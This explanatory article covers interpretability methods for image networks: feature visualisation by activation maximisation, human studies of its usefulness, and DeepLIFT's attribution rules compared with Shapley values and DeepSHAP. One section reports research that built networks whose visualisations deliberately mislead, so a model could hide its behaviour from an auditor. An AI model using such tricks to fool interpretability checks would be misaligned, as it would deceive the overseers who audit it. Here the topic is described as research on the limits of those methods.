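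Finding the input that most excites a deeper neuron does require a search. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, took a step in the direction of the gradient, rescaled the image to the average size of the images in the dataset, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising much. This search can get stuck at a local maximum, so they ran it from nine random starts. For networks trained on MNIST digits or on 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. Some of the patterns looked a bit like digits, others like corners. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. Erhan and colleagues suspected that it had worked before only because the earlier images were so simple.

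Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to their ImageNet classifier. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty:

$$\arg\max_I\ S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

The first term is the class score, and the second is the image's squared size multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which sets how much large pixel values cost. The basic loop is short:

1. Start from a blank image in which every value is zero. (Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so "blank" here means the average training image.)
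2. Run the forward pass, then use backpropagation to get the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a small step $\eta$ in the direction that improves the objective: $I \leftarrow I + \eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I\right)$.
4. Go back to step 2, leaving the network's weights fixed throughout.

With the weights of 3 and 4, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the image goes from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), then to (0.57, 0.76), and approaches (3, 4), where the penalty cancels the gradient. In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the image changes, because ReLUs switch on and off. Simonyan and colleagues' class pictures tend to show several aspects of the object at once, unlike a photograph of a single dog.

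Simonyan and colleagues again used the class score rather than the softmax probability, which can rise merely because other classes' scores fall. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class's probability changes at a rate of 0.22 with its own score and −0.16 with the runner-up's. Removing evidence for the runner-up therefore raises the probability nearly three quarters as much as adding evidence for the top class. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

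Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill, also got better pictures from scores than from probabilities, but they suggest that the softmax may simply make the search harder. This is also plausible. When 1,000 classes have equal scores, a small increase in one class's score raises its probability by only about 0.001 times as much, so the search starts very slowly.

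### Noise, and what it takes to remove it

If only the image's size is constrained, the result is usually noise. The neuron responds strongly to a fine, meaningless-looking texture that never occurs in photographs.

Some arithmetic makes this less surprising. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the gradient for each is 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 0.01 in the favourable direction then raises the score by about 15, although a person would barely see the change. Real gradients don't stay constant, but it is often much easier to raise a score with thousands of tiny scattered changes than by forming a recognisable dog. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, exploit the same weakness. Olah and colleagues also attribute the noise to pooling layers and convolutions that skip pixels,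 because both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say that nobody fully understands it.

The penalty on squared size can't remove it, because shuffling an image's pixels leaves the penalty unchanged. Researchers therefore add other constraints, called regularisers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several and produced more recognisable pictures than earlier attempts. Each regulariser builds in an assumption about what the picture should look like.

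A frequency penalty discourages rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. For example, the four-pixel rows 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1 have equal squared sizes, but the squared differences between neighbours add up to 1 in the first row and 3 in the second. The penalty is therefore lower for the first row, which looks like an edge, than for the second, which looks like noise. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. But the frequency penalty still penalises edges, so it weakens real ones too, and it would misrepresent a neuron that detects fine texture.

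Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, often with some rotation and rescaling. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, changed the scale by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees and then shifted again by up to 8 pixels, repeating this 2,560 times per picture. Moving the image disrupts noise that depends on the exact alignment of pixels, but leaves a dog's snout recognisable. Jitter therefore assumes that such small movements don't matter to the neuron. That's reasonable for a snout detector, but the picture would be misleading for a neuron that does depend on exact alignment.

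Learned priors are the strongest constraint. One version searches over the inputs of an image generator instead of over pixels, so every candidate looks more or less like a photograph. Olah and colleagues consider these pictures the most realistic but the hardest to interpret, because some of the content may come from the generator. A generator trained only on pictures of dogs on grass will put grass in the picture for a dog neuron, whether or not the neuron responds to grass.

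Without regularisers, the pictures reflect the network but are mostly unreadable, but very strong regularisers make the method much like searching through real photographs, including the accidental correlations it was supposed to avoid. Olah and colleagues also changed how the search represents the image, adjusting frequencies and colours separately so that fine detail grows more slowly. In principle this speeds up the search without changing the best image, though they can't tell whether in practice it also steers the search towards different images.

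### Channels, directions and neurons with several meanings

*Feature Visualization* applied these methods to the hidden layers of GoogLeNet. The search can maximise the activation of one neuron at one position, or of a whole channel, which is the same detector applied at every position. Most of the article's pictures were made by maximising channels.

A single picture can easily mislead about what a channel detects. The picture for one channel had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then produced several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had fur. Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed that it responds to fur texture, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.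 However, the extra term can also add irrelevant details, including eyes.

For another neuron, the same technique produced cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so the features share neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, A to D, and each feature activates a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so the layer can represent six features. If cats activate A and B, and cars activate A and C, then neuron A is polysemantic. But the sum A + B − C − D is 2 for cats and zero or less for each of the other five features, so a combination of neurons can have a clear meaning even when no single neuron does. This scheme fails when too many features occur together. If an image contains both a cat and the feature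 that activates C and D, the sum is 0 and no longer indicates a cat.

A weighted sum of this kind is a direction in activation space, and activation maximisation works on directions as well as on single neurons. When Olah and colleagues maximised the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron, the resulting image was a black and white mosaic. Images for random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than those for single neurons. The researchers admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose good directions.

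*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined these pictures with attribution. For a given photograph, it ranks channels by how much they contribute to a class, using activation times gradient. It shows each channel's picture in place of its index, so a reader sees floppy ears, snouts and fur. Pictures can show distinctions that words would miss, such as those between ear detectors that respond to different lengths and degrees of droopiness.

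A layer has hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, far too many to inspect this way. So the article groups neurons that are active together, using matrix factorisation, a standard way to summarise a large table with a few patterns. The groups are much easier to read, but grouping loses information, and every photograph needs its own set of groups.

The display is reliable only if each picture accurately represents its channel and the attribution is correct, and the article questions both assumptions. It also uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seem unusually meaningful, so other networks may well be harder to interpret.

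### Do the pictures help people predict a neuron's response?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. In some trials these were synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method, and in others they were real photographs. Participants then had to say which of two new photographs strongly activated the channel.

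In the first experiment, 10 participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no examples. The synthetic images therefore helped, but less than the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap was wider in the second experiment, where 23 participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With one example image instead of eighteen, the figures were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels known for their clear pictures made no significant difference.

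Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, and I think that's right for this use of the pictures. The result is less informative about other uses, such as comparing networks. The questions were also easy, because the two test photographs were at opposite extremes of activation.

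A different supposed advantage of synthetic images was that they might include only what a neuron responds to. Photographs can't easily show whether a neuron responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two nearly always appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this advantage by covering part of a photograph with a 90-by-90-pixel square. Participants saw two copies with the square in different places and judged which one activated the channel more.

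The study had 50 crowd workers in each of five conditions. They were right 60% of the time with no examples, 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs and other alternatives. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was right 63% of the time. The experiment did not find the advantage that synthetic images were supposed to have over the alternatives. A more precise test might still find one, because a large square separates an eye from a face only crudely.

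If polysemantic neurons exist because networks have too few neurons, larger networks might be easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. Photographs again helped participants more than synthetic images in every network where the study compared them. Training a network to resist adversarial examples improved its synthetic images considerably, which fits the idea that the noise and adversarial examples are related, but photographs remained far more helpful. Scores with photographs were around 80% for all the networks, but fell sharply when the test images were less extreme.

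### Accurate maxima and misleading pictures

Even when a search finds the input that excites a neuron most, that input can look nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that detects random noise. Suppose each pixel of the noise varies around grey, and the neuron's activation is higher the more probable an image is as noise. Grey is the most probable value for every pixel, so a plain grey square maximises the activation. But real noise looks like television static and practically never like a grey square.

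In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately built networks that produce misleading pictures. In one, they added a unit that copies a "feather" unit when the input is a photograph and a "donut" unit when the input is a synthetic image. A small classifier can easily tell the two kinds of input apart because the search starts from noise and never produces an image that looks like a photograph. Activation maximisation therefore produces a donut, even though the unit ignores donuts in photographs. Altering the whole final layer this way reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

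The second trick needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so an added unit can stay at zero for all photographs and switch on only when the activation is higher than any photograph produces. The added unit then determines the synthetic image without affecting how the network classifies photographs.

Hardly anyone has a reason to sabotage a network this way, although a company that wanted to hide something from an auditor might. More worryingly, Geirhos and colleagues found that even ordinary networks process the pictures along largely different paths from photographs, whereas a good picture of a "cat" unit should activate much the same hidden units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the pictures are guaranteed to be reliable only if we already know a lot about the network. They still think the method is useful,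 and I agree that it can suggest what a neuron does, but the suggestion then needs checking on real images, as Olah and colleagues did with the fur channel.

### Vision transformers

Researchers developed most of these techniques on convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and combines information across them at every layer. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no generally accepted way to produce synthetic images for vision transformers, so they left these networks out of that part of their study.

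*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies a technique called MACO to the class scores and intermediate layers of vision transformers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) presents a single framework for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and uses it to generate adversarial examples as well as explanations.

*VITAL* (2025) reports that most earlier methods, including MACO, produce highly repetitive patterns and work poorly on newer architectures. In one of its tests, a separate classifier recognised the intended class in 13% of MACO's images for a convolutional network, compared with 69% of real ImageNet photographs. *VITAL*'s images are cleaner, including those for transformers, but it acknowledges that every method handles complex spatial arrangements poorly.

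Researchers also still use real images, though sometimes only parts of them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies features that a second network extracts from a transformer's activations. In the early layers, a feature is often active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so it is hard to tell from the whole image what the feature responds to. The paper therefore shows the individual patches that activate each feature most.

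## How does DeepLIFT divide an output among the neurons and inputs behind it?

DeepLIFT explains why a particular input, such as a photograph, got a particular score, whereas an artificial image that excites a neuron gives some idea of what the neuron responds to in general. DeepLIFT works even where the gradient is zero, as it is for network A, $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - a - b)$, at $a = b = 1$. It compares the network's complete state on two inputs, so it includes the change in output that occurs between them before the ReLU reaches zero.

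The calculation described by Shrikumar and colleagues runs in this order:

1. Choose a reference input, meaning something neutral to measure against. For MNIST digits, they use an all-black image, since black is the background of every digit.
2. Run the network on the reference and record every neuron's activation $x^0$, its reference activation.
3. Run the network on the actual input, record every activation $x$, and subtract to get each neuron's difference from reference, $\Delta x = x - x^0$.
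4. Choose an output and work backwards from it, giving every neuron and input a number called a multiplier.
5. Multiply each multiplier by the matching difference. The product is the contribution of that neuron or input.

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with the 20 to 300 gradients that integrated gradients usually needs. For network A with a reference of (0, 0), the first three steps give:

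| | Reference | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum inside the ReLU, $z = 1 - a - b$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| ReLU output, $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output, $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU is inactive on the actual input, but its difference from reference is −1, and DeepLIFT uses that difference.

### Contributions, multipliers and the chain rule

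Let $t$ be the output to explain and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the neurons in some earlier layer. The contribution $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT attributes to the difference in $x_i$. It can be negative. The contributions must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is the same requirement as completeness in integrated gradients, except that it also applies to hidden layers. The neurons in the sum must be enough to compute $t$, and none can be redundant. In the small digit classifier, the 784 pixels and the 100 hidden neurons each meet this condition. The two sets of contributions therefore have the same total, and adding them together would count everything twice.

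Summation-to-delta alone says little about who gets what. A method that gave the whole difference to the top left pixel of every image would satisfy it perfectly. The division comes from rules for each kind of operation in the network, and it's easiest to state those rules with multipliers:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier is like a gradient, but it describes the whole change from reference to input rather than an extremely small one. If a neuron rises by 4 and contributes 2 to the output, its multiplier is 0.5.

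Suppose the neurons $x_i$ feed a hidden layer $y_j$, which feeds the output $t$. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers for the two steps in the way backpropagation combines rates:

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}$$

To see that this preserves the sum, multiply each $m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ by $\Delta x_i$, add up over all $i$ and change the order of the sums:

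$$\sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}\, \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t} \Big( \sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, \Delta x_i \Big) = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta t$$

The bracket sums the contributions of all the $x_i$ to one hidden neuron, so it equals $\Delta y_j$ if the rule for that neuron satisfies summation-to-delta. The last step uses the same property between the hidden layer and the output. The argument can be repeated for any number of layers, so anyone designing a rule for a new operation only has to check that it satisfies summation-to-delta at that operation.

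The proof shows that the chain rule is consistent with summation-to-delta, but not that it is the only possible rule. In Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 version, the chain rule follows from an assumption called linear composition, under which a neuron receives credit through each neuron it feeds, in proportion to its share of that neuron's difference. The assumption is sensible, but it makes DeepLIFT an approximation, as the comparison with Shapley values below shows.

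### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers weighted sums, including convolutions. If $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, subtracting the reference run from the actual run removes the bias $b$ and leaves $\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$. The contributions and multipliers are then

$$C_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = w_i\, \Delta x_i, \qquad m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = w_i$$

Biases never get a share, because they are the same in both runs.

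The Rescale rule covers functions with one input, such as ReLU. There is nobody to share the credit with, so the single input gets the entire difference:

$$C_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \Delta y, \qquad m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

On a graph of the function, this multiplier is the slope of the straight line from the reference point to the actual point, while the gradient is the slope at the actual point. If $\Delta x$ is very close to zero, the division becomes unstable, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient instead, which the ratio approaches as $\Delta x$ shrinks.

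For a ReLU, the two slopes differ only if the neuron switches on or off between the two runs:

| Input to the ReLU, reference | Input to the ReLU, actual | Gradient | Rescale multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

This also makes Rescale easy to program. Deng and colleagues describe running ordinary backpropagation with this ratio in place of each activation function's derivative, then multiplying the result by the input minus the reference.

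In **Network A**, the multiplier is −1 from $h$ to $y$, −1/−2 = 0.5 through the ReLU, and −1 from each input to the sum. Their product is 0.5. Each input changed by 1, so each contributes 0.5, and the contributions add up to the output's rise of 1.

**Network B**, $y = \max(0, x - 10)$, has a reference output of 0 when the reference input is 0. At $x = 10.01$, the ReLU's input has risen by 10.01 and its output by 0.01, so the multiplier is 0.01/10.01 and $x$ contributes 0.01. Just above the threshold, $x$ gets credit only for the excess over 10, so its contribution doesn't jump to 10.01 as it does with gradient times input.

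Integrated gradients gave the same answers as the Rescale rule for both networks, as it always does for a network with a single layer of ReLUs. The input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the straight line from reference to input, so the average gradient through the ReLU equals the Rescale multiplier. In deeper networks the two methods can disagree, because later neurons no longer change at a constant rate.

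In an example from the 2016 paper, DeepLIFT gives two inputs unequal shares of a change in output. Both inputs have a reference value of 0 and an actual value of −1. The output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because a ReLU with an activation of 2 on the reference switches off. Weights of 1 and 2, a bias of 2, and an output equal to 0.1 plus 0.2 times the ReLU's activation reproduce these numbers. The gradient is zero for both inputs, but DeepLIFT attributes a third of the 0.4 fall to the first input and two thirds to the second.

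How much Rescale improves on simpler methods depends on the network's biases. Deng and colleagues report a proof that Rescale matches a widely used form of layer-wise relevance propagation if the network has no biases and its activation functions output zero for an input of zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older method for passing an output back through a network, and with ReLUs, this form of it is also equivalent to gradient times input. So for the bias-free digit classifier with a black reference, all three methods produce the same map, and Rescale's extra forward pass doesn't improve it.

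### The RevealCancel rule

**Network C** computes the smaller of two inputs as $y = a - \max(0, a - b)$. With $a = 3$, $b = 2$ and a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. Input $a$ therefore contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and input $b$ contributes 2 through the ReLU. Integrated gradients gives the same totals.

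The ReLU's input rose by only 1 because $a$ pushed it up by 3 and $b$ pulled it down by 2. Rescale uses only the net change, so it can't register that without $a$ there would have been nothing for $b$ to cancel. The RevealCancel rule treats the two pushes separately. It splits the change in the neuron's input into a positive part $\Delta x^+$, which adds up all the terms $w_i \Delta x_i$ that are above zero, and a negative part $\Delta x^-$, which adds up those below zero. For a function $y = f(x)$, it then defines

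$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big]$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big]$$

In words, the positive part gets the average of two effects: the change it causes when it arrives first, and the change it causes when the negative part is already there. The negative part gets the same treatment. Each part has its own multiplier:

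$$m_{\Delta x^+ \Delta y^+} = \frac{\Delta y^+}{\Delta x^+}, \qquad m_{\Delta x^- \Delta y^-} = \frac{\Delta y^-}{\Delta x^-}$$

In network C, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −2. If the positive part is added first, it raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3. If it is added second, the ReLU's input rises from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the positive part's average effect is 2. The negative part changes nothing if it is added first, because the output is already 0, and lowers the output from 3 to 1 if it is added second, so its average effect is −1. The two averages add up to 1, the actual rise in the ReLU's output.

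The positive part came entirely from $a$ and the negative part entirely from $b$, so $a$ contributes 2 to the ReLU and $b$ contributes −1. The output is $a$ minus the ReLU, so $a$ gets 3 − 2 = 1 and $b$ gets 0 − (−1) = 1. In general, with zero references and positive inputs, each input gets half of the smaller input's value. Writing the same function as $b - \max(0, b - a)$ also gives 1 and 1.

For networks A and B, RevealCancel gives the same answers as Rescale. In each network, every input pushes the ReLU in the same direction, so one of the two parts is zero and nothing cancels.

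A hidden neuron passes both its positive and negative parts to the next layer. Both count towards the positive part of the next sum if the neuron's overall effect on that sum is positive, and towards the negative part if the effect is negative. A neuron whose parts are 2 and −2 has an overall difference of 0, so a multiplier of zero would satisfy summation-to-delta, but no contribution would pass back through the neuron to whatever produced the 2 and the −2. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by using half of the connecting weight as the multiplier for each part.

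### When cancellation is only noise

RevealCancel isn't always the better choice. Suppose the ReLU in network B, which needs an input above 10 to switch on, receives the sum of two signals, 12 and −8, whose references are both 0. The sum is 4, so the ReLU outputs 0, as it did for the reference. Rescale gives both signals a contribution of 0. RevealCancel gives the positive signal 1 and the negative signal −1, because 12 by itself would have produced an output of 2.

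The RevealCancel result is informative if the second signal is really suppressing the first. But if a detector's threshold is there to filter out weak, random matches, RevealCancel fills the map with meaningless contributions that cancel out, so Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale. The choice can differ from layer to layer. For DNA sequences, they preferred Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one.

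Some operations need other rules. The 2016 version includes one for products, which occur in networks whose gates multiply one signal by another. If $y = x_1 x_2$, then $x_1$ contributes $\Delta x_1 (x_2^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x_2)$ and $x_2$ contributes $\Delta x_2 (x_1^0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta x_1)$. For example, if $x_1$ rises from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 1 to 2, the product rises by 5, and the rule assigns 3 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. For a max operation, the 2016 rule assigns the entire difference to the largest input. The 2017 paper still lists the treatment of max operations as an open question.

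### Why explain the class score?

If DeepLIFT starts from a probability, summation-to-delta can shrink an input's contribution even when that input adds more to the score. A sigmoid, $\sigma(y) = 1/(1 + e^{-y})$, turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the score is $y = x_1 + x_2$, with references of 0, so the reference probability is 0.5. If $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ gets all of the 0.5 difference. If $x_1 = x_2 = 100$, the probability is again almost exactly 1, so the two inputs split the same 0.5 and $x_1$ gets only 0.25, although its value has doubled.

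(The 2017 paper prints the output in the second case as "very close to 0". This must be a slip for 1, since the sigmoid of 200 is almost exactly 1 and the two contributions of 0.25 have to add up to a rise from 0.5.)

Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the score before the sigmoid or softmax, which gives $x_1$ a contribution of 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. The drawback is that a large contribution to the score may make no practical difference to the probability, since a score of 50 already puts the probability very close to 1.

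With several classes, there is a further complication. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a pixel that contributes 3 to each of three classes has no effect on the prediction. To remove such contributions, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the average over all $n$ classes. If a pixel contributes $C_k$ to the score of class $k$, its normalised contribution to class $c$ is

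$$\tilde{C}_c = C_c - \frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}{n}$$

The pixel with contributions of 3, 3 and 3 now gets 0, 0 and 0. One with contributions of 4, 1 and 1 gets 2, −1 and −1. The normalised contributions to a class now add up to the change in its score relative to the average score, rather than the change in the score itself. The normalisation makes no difference when explaining why the network chose an 8 over a 3, because subtracting one class's contributions from another's removes the average anyway.

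The contributions assigned to inputs can be ambiguous in a similar way. A DNA network usually receives four numbers per position, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. Weights of 2, 0, 0 and 0 then produce the same outputs as weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 with the bias lowered by 1. But with an all-zero reference, A contributes 2 in the first version and 3 in the second. The 2016 paper advises subtracting the mean weight at each position and adjusting the bias to keep the outputs unchanged, after which A contributes 1.5 in both.

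### Shapley values

RevealCancel's averaging over two orders of arrival comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a standard way to divide a joint payoff. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the Shapley value with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose Ann alone would earn the company 4, Bob alone 2, and both together 10. If Ann arrives first, she adds 4 and Bob adds 6. If Bob arrives first, he adds 2 and Ann adds 8. The Shapley value is each person's average contribution over the possible orders, so Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 4.

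For a set $D$ of $n$ players, with $v(S)$ the payoff when only the players in $S$ take part, player $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

In a network, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. An input has its actual value when it takes part and its reference value when it is absent. For network C at (3, 2), the output is 2 when both inputs take part and 0 otherwise. The input added second therefore contributes 2 and the first contributes 0, so $a$ and $b$ each get an average of 1 over the two possible orders.

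Computing exact Shapley values for images is rarely practical, since even the pixels of an MNIST digit form about $10^{236}$ different groups. DeepLIFT is an approximation that takes much less computation. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) pointed out that DeepLIFT's contributions are the Shapley values of a linearised network. For the Rescale rule, this network replaces each ReLU with the straight line through its reference and actual points. The whole network is then one weighted sum, so each input contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which the inputs are added.

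*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) explains the two rules in terms of Shapley values. Rescale treats the weighted sum entering the ReLU as a single player, computes its exact Shapley value, and divides that value among the inputs in proportion to their terms in the sum. RevealCancel treats the positive and negative parts of the sum as two players, computes their exact Shapley values, and divides each value proportionally among the inputs in that part. It can therefore still go wrong when inputs in the same part depend on each other.

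A fourth network, $y = \max(0, a + b - 4)$ at $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, is an example. Neither input alone can activate it, so the Shapley values are equal, but both DeepLIFT rules give more credit to the larger input:

| | A (1, 1) | B (10.01) | C (3, 2) | $\max(0, a + b - 4)$ (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 and 2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| RevealCancel | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
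| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues tests the approximation on a single ReLU with four inputs and a bias of 100. They drew 100 sets of inputs at random between −1,000 and 1,000 and compared each rule's attributions with exact Shapley values. A modified RevealCancel came much closer than Rescale and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. This is a very small test, and errors can build up over the many layers of a real network.

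### Is the Shapley value the right standard?

The best-known argument for using Shapley values to divide a model's output among its features comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) for Shapley values used in this way. Their first requirement is that the attributions, plus a constant for the output with every feature missing, add up to the model's output. The second is that a missing feature gets zero attribution. The third, which they call consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features, its attribution doesn't fall. Building on older results in game theory, they show that only Shapley values satisfy all three.

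DeepLIFT satisfies the first two, so it must sometimes violate consistency, as it does between the fourth network in the table and network C. By itself, $a$ adds 0 in both networks. If $b$ is present, $a$ adds 1 in the fourth network and 2 in network C. The effect of $a$ is never smaller in network C, yet its Rescale contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit themselves. In one story, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns $1 for each correct answer by the top scorer, or $5 in total. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while the 2016 DeepLIFT rule for max operations gives the top scorer all $5. Answers from 52 people agreed much better with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT. This supports the idea that Shapley values match people's sense of a fair division, at least for very simple functions. It is weaker evidence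 about which division best describes a network's calculation, because the most accurate division need not be one that people consider fair.

The uniqueness result also leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues distinguishes three main answers:

- Baseline Shapley values replace an absent feature with a fixed reference value, as DeepLIFT does.
- Marginal Shapley values average over replacements taken from real examples, ignoring the features that are present.
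- Conditional Shapley values average only over replacements that are plausible given the features that are present.

All three meet the formal requirements, each for its own definition of the payoff, but their results can differ greatly. The review describes a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. Body mass index still gets a high conditional Shapley value because it is correlated with features the model does use, such as arm circumference. Its marginal value would be zero, but calculating marginal values involves testing the model on unrealistic combinations, such as one person's weight with another person's body mass index. The better choice depends on whether one wants to know what the model calculates or what information its predictions depend on.

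### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP combines DeepLIFT's backward pass with Shapley values. In Lundberg and Lee's original version, the reference is the average of the training inputs. The method computes Shapley values for each small component of the network and passes them back as multipliers, so it can handle a max operation properly, dividing the $5 in the story into $3, $2 and $0.

A single average reference is a poor substitute for many real ones if the network isn't linear. Take network B with $x = 12$, so the output is 2, and suppose the data contain two reference inputs, 0 and 20. Their average is 10, which gives an output of 0, so DeepLIFT assigns $x$ a contribution of 2. The real references give outputs of 0 and 10, which average 5. The output of 2 is 3 below that average, so the attribution should be −3.

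The 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues fixes this by computing attributions against each reference separately and then averaging them:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} \phi(x, x')$$

$D$ is now the set of references, and $\phi(x, x')$ is the attribution for input $x$ against reference $x'$. In the example, the two attributions are 2 − 0 = 2 and 2 − 10 = −8, which average to −3. They prove that averaging over references gives the correct marginal Shapley values if each attribution is an exact Shapley value. The proof is short because a Shapley value is already an average of differences, and the order of averaging doesn't matter.

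DeepLIFT's separate attributions aren't exact, however, so DeepSHAP isn't either. The 2022 review classifies DeepSHAP as biased but not random, so it always gives the same answer for the same references, but that answer can be wrong. Adding references doesn't remove this error, and each one needs its own backward pass.

Using many references helps with the black ball, which is missing from the map when the reference is black. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained a network on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and explained it using either one black image or 1,000 random training images as references. Dark pixels got very little attribution with the black image, even where they looked important, but a large share with the 1,000 images. The researchers judged the second result more sensible by eye, but the bias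 against dark pixels that they set out to remove follows directly from the arithmetic.

The set of references also determines what the attributions explain. In the same paper, a network estimates the risk of dying within fifteen years from health survey data. For a 74-year-old man, comparison with the whole survey population mainly emphasises his age and sex, which a doctor could have guessed. When the references are other older men, his sex no longer matters, his age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more, because he is more active than most men of his age.

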